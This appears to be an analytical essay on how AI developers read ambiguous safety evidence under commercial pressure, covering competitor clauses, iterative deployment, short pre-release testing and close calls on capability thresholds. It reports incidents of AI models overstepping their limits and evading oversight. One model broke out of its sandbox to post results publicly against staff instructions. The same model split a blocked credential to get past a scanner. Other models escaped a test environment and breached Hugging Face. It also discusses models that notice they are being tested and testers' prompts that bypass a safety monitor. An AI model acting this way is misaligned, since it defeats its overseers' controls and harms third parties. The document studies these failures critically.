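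The three researchers found, to their surprise, that disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. Suppose each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and *e* is 1. If neither team knows its own skill or the other's, both choose safety of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If they know both, the leader's safety equals its lead, so it cuts safety most when the race is close. The lead averages one third, so the chance of disaster averages 67%.

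That is a problem for competitor clauses, since both companies' policies give them a reason to track rivals' progress. Information about safeguards should have a better effect. If each team could promise to match the other's safety and verify that the other had kept its promise, both could choose complete safety and the leader would still win on skill. Neither team would be worse off than in the race, and the disaster would not happen. The second row of Anthropic's table is a promise of this kind, although it takes effect only when all the relevant competitors are already careful. If every developer adopted the same rule, they could all end up safe, but they could also all wait for someone else to act first.

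The model has a single prize, and its teams know exactly how much risk each safety cut creates, so ambiguous test results play no part. Real developers release many AI models, sell them to customers and answer to governments. The result is best taken as a reason why well-meaning developers might cut safety without any error of judgement, so a cut is weaker evidence of poor judgement.

### Do rivals' actions count as given?

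Anthropic defines marginal risk by comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", so the comparison depends on which risks count as unavoidable. In the race model, how much safety one team adopts depends on what the other does, and real developers also respond to each other's releases. If Anthropic's progress makes OpenAI hurry, some of the danger from OpenAI's models is avoidable, and Anthropic could help avoid it.

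Max Tegmark makes a version of this point. He chairs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. On 18 November 2026, the institute published a statement condemning Anthropic's pursuit of AI that can build its own successors. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), Tegmark called Anthropic the worst offender and claimed that its leaders warn in public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI is their competitive advantage.

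The claim about investors is Tegmark's own, but there is better evidence that Anthropic isn't merely keeping up. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that METR found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. A developer moving that fast can't treat the industry's pace as something others impose on it.

Anthropic's best reply is that it wants rules that would slow every developer. Amodei has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations and for measures to stop AI improving itself without human control. A company can consistently support such rules while refusing to slow down alone. But the strength of this reply depends on how Anthropic behaves until the rules exist. A developer that wants a general slowdown could at least avoid pushing its competitors to move faster.

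Mowshowitz has a simpler objection. Anthropic describes its recommendations to the industry as what it would take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, so by Anthropic's own account, a developer that does less is not doing enough. He cites the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic fails to meet its own recommended standards, at least while it is ahead, then voluntary self-governance has largely failed. Anthropic would probably agree with much of this, since it writes in the policy that outside bodies should ultimately decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough.

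### Judging a competitor from outside

A competitor clause requires a developer to interpret ambiguous evidence about its rivals as well as about its own models, and the evidence about rivals is worse. A developer can test its own model for months, with the filters removed and full access to the staff who built it. It knows its rivals mainly through their published reports, their products and rumour. It can try to get round a rival's filters, but it can't inspect the rival's monitoring or protection against theft, and companies have good reasons to keep the details of their security secret. The developer may therefore struggle to tell whether a rival is being careful.

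Commercial pressure would predictably push companies toward concluding that their competitors are careless, which is the convenient conclusion under both companies' clauses. Under Anthropic's clause, it is also convenient to find that the competition is close, because a company without a significant lead has no duty to delay to protect one. The lawsuit experiments suggest that people in this position would believe their own conclusions. Staff who already think their company is more careful than its rivals may also readily accept evidence that a rival is careless.

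A small error in judging competitors could remove a company's obligation to delay. Suppose Anthropic's executives decide that "clear evidence" of a lead means being 90% sure that no competitor will have a highly capable model within six months. If a neutral observer would be 92% sure but the executives are only 85% sure, the company would not have to delay, and nobody outside it could show that it had misjudged a rival's secret research.

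Defenders of the clauses can point out that developers would think about their competitors anyway. A written rule at least makes the reasoning public. OpenAI has promised to share information that supports any claim to be safer than a rival, and Anthropic must publish how a comparison with competitors affected its decision. This is better than executives making the same comparison in private, as long as the developer invokes the rule.

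Developers could tighten the rules without giving up the argument behind them by stating in advance what would count as evidence that a rival is close or careless. Anthropic could also reverse the burden of proof in its first row, so that it would delay a highly capable model unless it had clear evidence that a competitor was about to build one. It would then sometimes delay when it had no real lead and lose customers without any benefit, but under the present wording it will sometimes release a dangerous model when it could safely have waited.

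## The case for frequent release, and the time it leaves for testing

A developer that delays a release may lose customers. Advocates of iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and fixing problems as use reveals them, think it also loses the chance to find out what is wrong with its model. They argue that a slow developer can be more dangerous than a fast one because it takes fewer, larger steps and discovers each problem later. But a fast schedule also limits the time for testing each model.

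### Why small steps might be safer

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, gives the fullest version of the argument. OpenAI used to expect a sudden leap from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. A developer that expects a leap should practice by treating today's models with more caution than they seem to need, and OpenAI says this is why it at first withheld its early model GPT-2. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. On this view, the best preparation for the next model is experience with the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI calls its release of ChatGPT a Rorschach test, because observers saw either a danger or a chance to learn, depending on whether they expected a sudden leap or gradual progress.

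If AI improves at a given speed, a developer that releases more often takes smaller steps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into a single score for each model. OpenAI took five releases to go from a score of 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.6 with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, not counting smaller and "Pro" versions. The largest single rise was 3.9 points, and the median gap between releases was seven weeks.

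Real use can also reveal failures too rare for any test to find. Anthropic says in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card that its automated audit of the model's behaviour covered about 100,000 queries and was certain to miss some very rare failures. A failure that happens once in a million queries would have had about a 10% chance of appearing in that audit. If customers then sent the model ten million queries a day, the failure would happen about ten times a day, and a few more weeks of testing would not make up the difference.

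OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes behaviour that the company's tests had missed but that appeared when staff used a new model able to work alone for long periods. Staff told the model to post some results only on Slack, but the project's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, and posted the results on GitHub. On another occasion, a scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it disguised the credential in two pieces and reassembled them later. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

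This is good evidence that use reveals what tests miss. But OpenAI learned it from its own staff's use of an unreleased model, so the episode supports a monitored trial before release more than it supports frequent release. Even use before release isn't always low-stakes, since the OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face was also unreleased.

Learning from use works best when the harm is visible, limited and reversible. If a model deletes a customer's files, the customer will complain the same day, and the developer can withdraw the model. But someone who uses a model to help build a weapon will keep quiet about it. For that kind of danger, a year without trouble is weak evidence of safety, much like the shuttle's 24 successful flights. Even after years of releases, OpenAI misjudged its models' hacking ability. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber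 skills* reports that Brockman, the company's president, admitted this.

### Brundage's regret

According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticised the company's post when it appeared because he thought it biased OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This would put the burden of proof on those who think a release is unsafe, as it was on the night before Challenger's launch. The post doesn't go that far, since OpenAI accepts in it that some future models may be too risky for general release, and that it might then restrict them to trusted users or release only the tools they produce.

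Brundage went further in October 2026, after David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, Brundage said he was sorry to have helped popularise iterative deployment. He said it might have made sense briefly around GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, but no longer did. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon told him not to regret it, calling iterative deployment "a massive success" and arguing that if AI has now become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned this because of iterative deployment.

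This defence is partly right, since much of what people know about how models misbehave comes from using them. But it also makes the policy very hard to fault, because even a disaster would count as a lesson. Learning from a release is a good reason for it only if the developer couldn't have learned the same thing with less harm and will act on it.

Brundage then softened his position, writing that he has no regrets if the phrase only means getting some real-world experience. He objects to its "giving license to sloppiness", when developers ship flaws they already know about and so release faster without learning faster. For example, OpenAI learned something when its long-running model first escaped the sandbox. If the company had then sold the model without fixing the problem, its customers would mostly have rediscovered what its staff already knew.

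Another OpenAI employee, Joshua Achiam, wrote in response to Robinson that safety practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. This is a problem for the argument from small steps, which assumes that lessons from one model will hold for the next. If those lessons go out of date within about a year, developers have to learn and apply them quickly. OpenAI says in a statement of its principles that society needs to understand and integrate each level of capability in turn, and that this "requires time". Frequent release helps with this only if it leaves enough time between releases.

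### How long the testers had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the account to eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasts this with six months for GPT-4 and quotes a tester who said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Testers found some of GPT-4's concerning abilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly (2025).

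Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. In response to a complaint that testers were getting unfinished versions of its models, it said these versions were nearly identical to the final ones.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises another of the newspaper's criticisms, that OpenAI had promised demanding misuse tests that train a model on specialised data to draw out dangerous knowledge, but had run them only on older models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, for instance, gave such a result for the older GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI said that no standard required this kind of test and that it documented its methods openly.

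The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the decline. GPT-4's system card says that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before the launch, but doesn't say how long they had the model. METR also had more than a few days with o3 and the smaller o4-mini, although it still considered the time short. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR said it had used only simple tools and expected that more effort would have got better performance from the models.

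The longest list of testing times is by the blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some entries could be wrong. This is a selection:

| Model and launch | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
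| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks, with access from four weeks before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
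| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most kinds of serious risk, and only GPT-5 comes close to that. OpenAI's testing times have not declined steadily, and they lengthened for a while after early 2025. In this list, Anthropic mostly gave testers less time than OpenAI did, despite its reputation for caution. But developers often don't disclose these times, and the testers were looking for different things.

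Testers can do more in a short period when they have better access to the model. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and let METR read the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026).

Small steps can also make testing quicker, because an evaluator can build on the previous result. METR had already concluded that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it tests for, so it needed only two weeks to judge GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement". Building on earlier results is sensible as long as someone occasionally repeats the full evaluation. Otherwise each review compares a model only with the last one accepted, just as NASA's reviewers compared new O-ring damage with damage they had already accepted.

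The time available for testing Opus 4.6 affected what testers could conclude. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received an early version on 24 January 2026 and a second version two days later. It saw nothing badly wrong, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test, so its good behaviour proved little. Apollo thought better experiments would take significant time and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February without one. It was honest about the limits of the testing, and printed Apollo's statement that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

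### What a short test can find

Suppose a hidden dangerous ability takes testers 60 days to find on average, roughly the two months that GPT-4's testers needed, with the same chance of success each day. Suppose also, as in earlier examples, that there is a 5% chance before testing that a model has such an ability.

| Length of test | Chance of finding the ability | Chance the model has it if the test finds nothing |
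|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5% | 4.8% |
| One week | 11% | 4.5% |
| Four weeks (20 business days) | 37% | 3.2% |
| Six months | 95% | 0.3% |

A week without a discovery barely changes the estimate. The evaluator may be perfectly fair-minded and still know little more than when she began.

OpenAI's reply about automation amounts to saying that testing is now faster. It would have to be about 26 times faster for testers to find as much in a week as they once found in six months. Automation may well achieve that for questions someone has already thought to ask, since a computer can run thousands of them overnight, but it probably helps less with abilities nobody is looking for. Experience helps too, because later testers know where GPT-4's problems were. If abilities nobody is looking for now took an average of ten days to find instead of 60, testers would find about half of them in a week.

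Automation creates another problem when the model under test does the work, as when Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the tests used to evaluate it. Anthropic recognised in the system card that a model with bad intentions could use this access to influence the tests. It thought the risk was small, partly because its training was unlikely to produce such a model and partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in this one. The second reason is partly circular, because Anthropic had looked for that evidence partly with tests the model had helped to run. Anthropic also warned that teams under time pressure may accept code changes that they "don't fully understand".

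### Reports that arrived after the launch

OpenAI plans to publish its reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards alongside the launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. These reports wouldn't help much if testing were unfinished at launch. Outside experts were still probing versions of GPT-4o in late June 2024, about six weeks after its launch on 13 May. OpenAI had also reportedly sent invitations to the launch party before its safety team ran the tests. "We basically failed at the process", a source says in Windows Central.

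*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, lists METR's reports and their dates. The reports on o3 and GPT-5 are dated the day each model launched, the report on Claude 3.7 more than five weeks after launch, and the report on GPT-4o twelve weeks after. The list has no report on an individual model between November 2025 and June 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic together released about ten models. METR spent some of that time on broader reviews of developers' risks, so the gap doesn't prove that it couldn't keep up with releases.

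Anthropic found it hard to judge whether its newest models had crossed the next threshold for automating AI research, so it promised that every model more capable than Opus 4.5 would get the risk report that the threshold called for, whether or not the model had crossed it. This is a sound way to handle ambiguous evidence, because the decision to write a report doesn't depend on a close judgment. But Opus 4.6 had the same timing problem. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* came out on 10 February, five days after the model, and METR's *Featured Research* dates METR's review of the report to 12 March.

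The five days matter little if Anthropic had finished its analysis before the launch, as the system card suggests. The timing of METR's review is more serious because it appeared five weeks after Opus 4.6 and five weeks before Opus 4.7. Any objection in it came too late to delay the first model and left Anthropic little time to change the second.

### A trial that six newer models overtook

The problem is worse for slower studies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked in a real laboratory from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off, and 76 to use only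 the internet. No one taught the participants the techniques. Together, their tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

Two results support the reassuring reading. Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

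However, the AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more of its members completed the step. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was also too small for such difficult work. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. They calculated that with so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Someone who first thought "no effect" and "doubled odds" were equally likely should still give doubled odds about a 30% chance after seeing these results.

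By the time the paper appeared, on 18 February 2026, the models its participants had used were out of date. In the 180 days since the last session, six models released on four dates had set new records on Epoch AI's index: GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. The best model available to participants at the start, o3, scored 147.1, and the record when the paper appeared was 155.9. That increase is three times the one from o3 to GPT-5, a model participants had for only the last two weeks. The index measures general ability, so it can't show how much more the newer models would have helped in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from leading models.

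Six days after the paper came out, Anthropic published its complaint about how long laboratory studies take. Anthropic may have had this trial in mind, since one of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it belongs to. If developers saw the results before publication, they waited less time for them than the publication date suggests.

Faster publication would not solve the problem. Since February 2024 the median model has held the top position on the index for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks. Even a trial that began on a model's launch day and needed no time for analysis would usually end after another model had taken the lead. A developer could start the trial before launch, but would have to hold back a finished model for two months.

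A late result can still be useful. If the trial had found that mid-2025 models greatly helped beginners, everyone would have had reason to assume that later models did too. A reassuring result goes out of date with the next model, which may be better at helping. Slow studies can therefore give a developer good reason to stop, but they can rarely show that its newest model is safe. For that the developer has to rely on quick tests, and Anthropic's models already score well on most of the quick tests of biology capability.

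### What a bad result would have to do

An unwelcome test result can change a launch only if it arrives in time, is confirmed by any rerun, and seems serious enough to managers to miss a date the company has already promised to customers or investors. Suppose a test catches 70% of dangerous models, as in the earlier rerun example, but the result arrives before launch only half the time. Suppose also that staff rerun alarming results but not reassuring ones, that reruns confirm 70% of correct alarms, and that managers postpone the launch for half of those. The company would then postpone the launch of about 12% of dangerous models (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5).

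| | Results arrive in time half the time | Results always arrive in time |
|---|---|---|
| Staff rerun only alarms, and the date wins half the time | 12% stopped | 25% stopped |
| Staff accept alarms, and every alarm delays the launch | 35% stopped | 70% stopped |

All these numbers are invented, but they help separate two faults that look the same to outsiders. If staff are unbiased but have too little time for testing, the company releases 65% of dangerous models. If they have enough time but are biased, it releases 75%. A dangerous release is therefore weak evidence that anyone read the results in a self-serving way. To tell which fault was responsible, an investigator would need to know when each result arrived and what staff did next.

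Short tests and hopeful readings of the results make each other worse. A short test leaves more doubt, which makes a hopeful reading easier to justify, and a hopeful reader is less likely to ask for a longer test. Commercial pressure can also determine the release date. A company that allows a week for testing limits what its evaluators can learn, however fairly they read the results. The case for frequent release partly justifies short tests, since a developer can reasonably accept more doubt about a small step that it can reverse, though not much doubt about dangers that become visible only after they have done serious harm.

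### Launch dates that move

The best evidence that a fast schedule leaves enough time for testing would be that test results have delayed some launches. If 5% of models are dangerous, and a test catches 70% of those and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, it should raise an alarm before 22.5% of launches. A developer that releases ten models should expect about two alarms, and has an 8% chance of getting none. If all ten models came out on the planned day, either the alarms did not delay any launches or the tests were unlikely to raise alarms.

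That inference isn't conclusive, because a developer can sometimes respond to an alarm by adding a safeguard without changing the release date. Outsiders seldom know the planned date. Anthropic's pause in November 2026 was public, but outsiders normally wouldn't see a two-week delay for one more experiment. On a smaller scale, OpenAI interrupted its schedule in response to evidence when it paused staff use of its long-running model, though no customer was waiting for that model.

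Developers could make such delays visible with little effort. Before testing begins, a developer could give an outside body the planned launch date and its evaluators' estimates of how long each test needs, then publish both afterwards. It could also ask outside testers to state in the system card whether they had enough time. Apollo would have said that it did not have enough time to test Opus 4.6.

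## Which way close calls went in 2025 and 2026

A close call is a decision about whether a model crossed a threshold, or was safe enough to release, when the evidence could support either answer. If commercial pressure distorts how AI developers read ambiguous evidence, their close calls should tend to favor the answer that costs them less. What each answer would have cost matters more than the number of cautious decisions, because caution sometimes costs little, but developers rarely publish those costs.

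### Biology ratings for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its stronger, third-level safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon.

These safeguards rely largely on classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests from users and dangerous answers from the model. Anthropic considered the cost reasonable and could still sell the model.

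OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI gave it a "High" rating for biology, also as a precaution, and had not released a product with that rating before. OpenAI added extra monitoring and blocking of dangerous answers because of the rating, which it has since applied to its main models.

Later results show why this evidence is hard to interpret. OpenAI's recent models beat the median expert (22%) on a set of difficult virology questions but fall short of the median expert (42%) at finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol. Someone who looked at only one of these tests would be alarmed by the first but not the second.

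### What sixteen employees thought of Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026 Anthropic also had to consider whether its models could do AI research. Its threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model passed most of the automated tests. In one, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster, and Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. It scored 0.612 on a set of small research tasks, where only a score below 0.6 would have ruled the danger out. It failed some other tests, including one in which a compiler it wrote handled 66% of the harder cases, below the required 90%.

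Anthropic concluded that most of these tests could no longer help rule out the danger and said it would probably drop them. This is reasonable up to a point, since a model can pass short tests without being able to do a whole job. But if a failure would have been reassuring, a pass should be at least slightly worrying. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the model could do the job, and that the test is passed by every capable model and half of the incapable ones. A pass then raises the chance to 18%. If a developer takes comfort from failures but ignores passes, testing can only make it more confident that its model is safe.

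After the tests, the decision rested mainly on a survey of sixteen technical staff. Anthropic asked whether the model was more than 50% likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its tools and surrounding software. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do it. Some of these last five had given other answers that were inconsistent with this, such as very low estimates of how much the model helped them. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the result as 0 out of 16.

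Asking people to explain inconsistent answers is good practice, but Anthropic doesn't report questioning the other eleven. Following up selectively has the same flaw as rerunning only the alarming tests. If each of the eleven had a 10% chance of changing their mind when asked, there was a 69% chance that at least one would have changed their answer in the opposite direction (1 − 0.9^11).

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, found more problems with the survey. One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic had decided that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it more accurate to report fifteen answers below 50% and one unclear, and expected Anthropic to correct its report. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so if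 all sixteen had privately put the chance at 40%, the survey would still have found that nobody thought the model met the threshold. One heading also referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months, which may have nudged people towards a low answer.

METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but found no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure in them. It agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research and that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was very low. However, it relied heavily on its own tests and on the lack of any credible report of such automation during months of public use after launch. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

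The survey was a poor measure, but Anthropic had little commercial reason to favor its result. Crossing the threshold would have required security measures that Anthropic already had, plus a written argument that it had contained the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic wrote a report meeting that standard anyway, and described the case for ruling out the threshold as "more tenuous than for any previous model".

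Anthropic had more at stake in a second decision, about whether the same model had crossed the next biology threshold. If it had, Anthropic would have needed a fourth level of safeguards, which it doubted it could put in place alone. Under the policy then in force, it would probably have had to hold the model back. Anthropic was taking in roughly $50 million a day that quarter, although its older models would have kept selling during a delay.

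The main evidence came from a trial in which scientists with doctorates used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders looked for up to 18 critical failures, mistakes serious enough to spoil the work. Protocols written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, compared with 5.6 for the earlier Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 group had three days for the task and the Opus 4.5 group had four, so the higher failure count is less reassuring than it looks.

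In earlier rounds, an average below 4.5 failures would have been an important warning. After further analysis and advice from experts, Anthropic had lowered this threshold to 1.8, saying that this better represented the difficulty of turning a written protocol into real work. The change didn't affect the result, because the average of 6.6 was above both thresholds. But Opus 4.5 had come within 1.1 failures of the old threshold, and a later model that averaged four failures would no longer trigger the warning.

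Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted to "a substantial degree of uncertainty". Similar uncertainty about Opus 4 had led it to switch on the stronger safeguards. The evidence about Opus 4.6 was probably more reassuring, since a panel of more than a dozen experts also found that the model seldom produced new ideas and had poor judgement about which ideas would work. Still, Anthropic didn't take the precaution in the case where it would have been expensive.

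In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought Anthropic was right to release the model, but that the process was breaking down and might not get the right answer for a stronger one. He objected to Anthropic relying on a survey of its own employees, but thought other developers' systems were worse.

### Two burdens of proof for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, the same day that Anthropic released Opus 4.6. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes GPT-5.3-Codex as part of OpenAI's effort to win back its lead in AI coding. OpenAI made two close calls about the model.

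One close call concerned the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first to pass the warning scores on all three of the company's tests. It completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. But the simulations mostly lacked the defences of a well-protected target, and the model solved none of the challenges in one outside firm's test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI didn't know whether the model had reached the "High" level, but applied the rating because it couldn't rule this out.

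This caution inconvenienced some customers. OpenAI's new monitor sends some risky requests to a weaker model, and customers who often make such requests have to verify their identity. The monitor also raises many false alarms. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 24% of the answers it flagged belonged to the restricted categories, so it would sometimes block people doing legitimate security work. OpenAI could still launch the model, however. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes how it extended the approach to a general-purpose model a month later.

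OpenAI's testers found six prompts that got past the monitor on every test request, and the UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to find a prompt of this kind. OpenAI decided that these weaknesses did not have to delay the launch, reasoning that attackers would struggle to find them and would risk detection and a ban.

The other close call concerned OpenAI's own use of the model. The safeguards column of OpenAI's framework requires protection against misalignment before staff use a High-rated cyber model on a large scale, and sets no further condition. Misalignment means a model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by hiding its abilities or sabotaging research. The column describing the risk mentions a model escaping its controls when hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction.

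The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its own safety framework required. If so, OpenAI may also have broken California's Senate Bill 53, which makes such frameworks binding. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which in its view GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

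The critics are right on a plain reading of the safeguards column, though a second table in the framework gives OpenAI's account some support. That table lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a response to long-range autonomy in a High-rated model. But OpenAI wrote that it had only "recently realized" the wording was unclear, and it wrote this when the stricter reading was about to apply for the first time. Motivated reasoning could explain the timing, but so could the fact that people seldom study a rule closely until they have to use it.

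OpenAI's treatment of autonomy is harder to defend. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes and staff judgement, including that of the Safety Advisory Group. Some evidence in its own system card weighed against OpenAI's conclusion. Testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI thought the network simulations suggested better long-range autonomy.

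OpenAI assumed that the model had the hacking ability because it couldn't rule that out, but in the same document it assumed that the model lacked the autonomy ability because it had no evidence of it. If OpenAI had treated autonomy the way it treated hacking, even its own interpretation of the framework would have required the misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI had safeguards ready against customers using the model to hack, but not for internal use. Its internal monitor checked the model's actions only afterwards, and the company said it would not have been adequate. Under the stricter reading, OpenAI would probably have had to restrict its engineers' use of their best coding tool until it had built better safeguards.

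The law gave OpenAI little financial reason to prefer the stricter reading. The highest fine is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's side of the dispute. OpenAI was taking in about that much revenue every ten minutes in November 2026. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

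### Claude Mythos 5 and novel weapons

Anthropic made a close call in June 2026. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers, but it judged the model to be below the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

These two statements are compatible, because a model can save experts a lot of time without enabling them to make anything new. Anthropic drew this distinction in an earlier trial, where twenty PhD biologists produced plans for unusual but harmless work. Those who used Opus 4.6 scored about twice as high as those who had only the internet, but the judges thought no plan was both highly creative and likely to succeed. Anthropic had decided in advance that it would need to see some participants succeed completely.

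The alarming reading of Mythos 5 is that a large increase in speed may let well-resourced attackers succeed in making a new weapon, since they are the people most able to attempt one. An evaluator would need to know what limits these attackers, because speed matters a lot if the limit is the number of ideas they can test, but less if it is the quality of their best idea. Anthropic had admitted in February that it had only a limited understanding of these attackers, partly because it lacked access to restricted information.

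It is hard to say how much the alarming reading would have hurt Anthropic. Under the policy it adopted in February, the company no longer has to stop when a model crosses a biology threshold, so it had less to lose than with Opus 4.6. Its customers might still have disliked tighter restrictions, and governments might have asked why the model was available at all.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the highest cyber rating

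OpenAI's framework has a level above High for hacking, called "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal. OpenAI had committed to halting development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

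Some outsiders thought OpenAI had reached this level in July 2026, when two of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes three of them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met the definition on a plain reading, but he saw room for dispute because it wasn't clear that the flaws they had used were severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about the rating, but promised a technical report.

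The breach also reopened the February dispute. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which seemed to meet the condition of long-range autonomy that OpenAI had said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. These were newer models, so the breach doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong in February. But a company that had assumed the worst about autonomy in February would have had five months to build better protection before the breach.

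On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, would reach Critical. In February OpenAI had considered the same doubt about GPT-5.3-Codex enough to treat that model as High. But it waited 25 days before applying the rating to Astra, although it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. Fortune (2026) reports that tightening security for training and testing took "substantial engineering work".

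OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. The company gave a limited set of organisations access first and reserved the model's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

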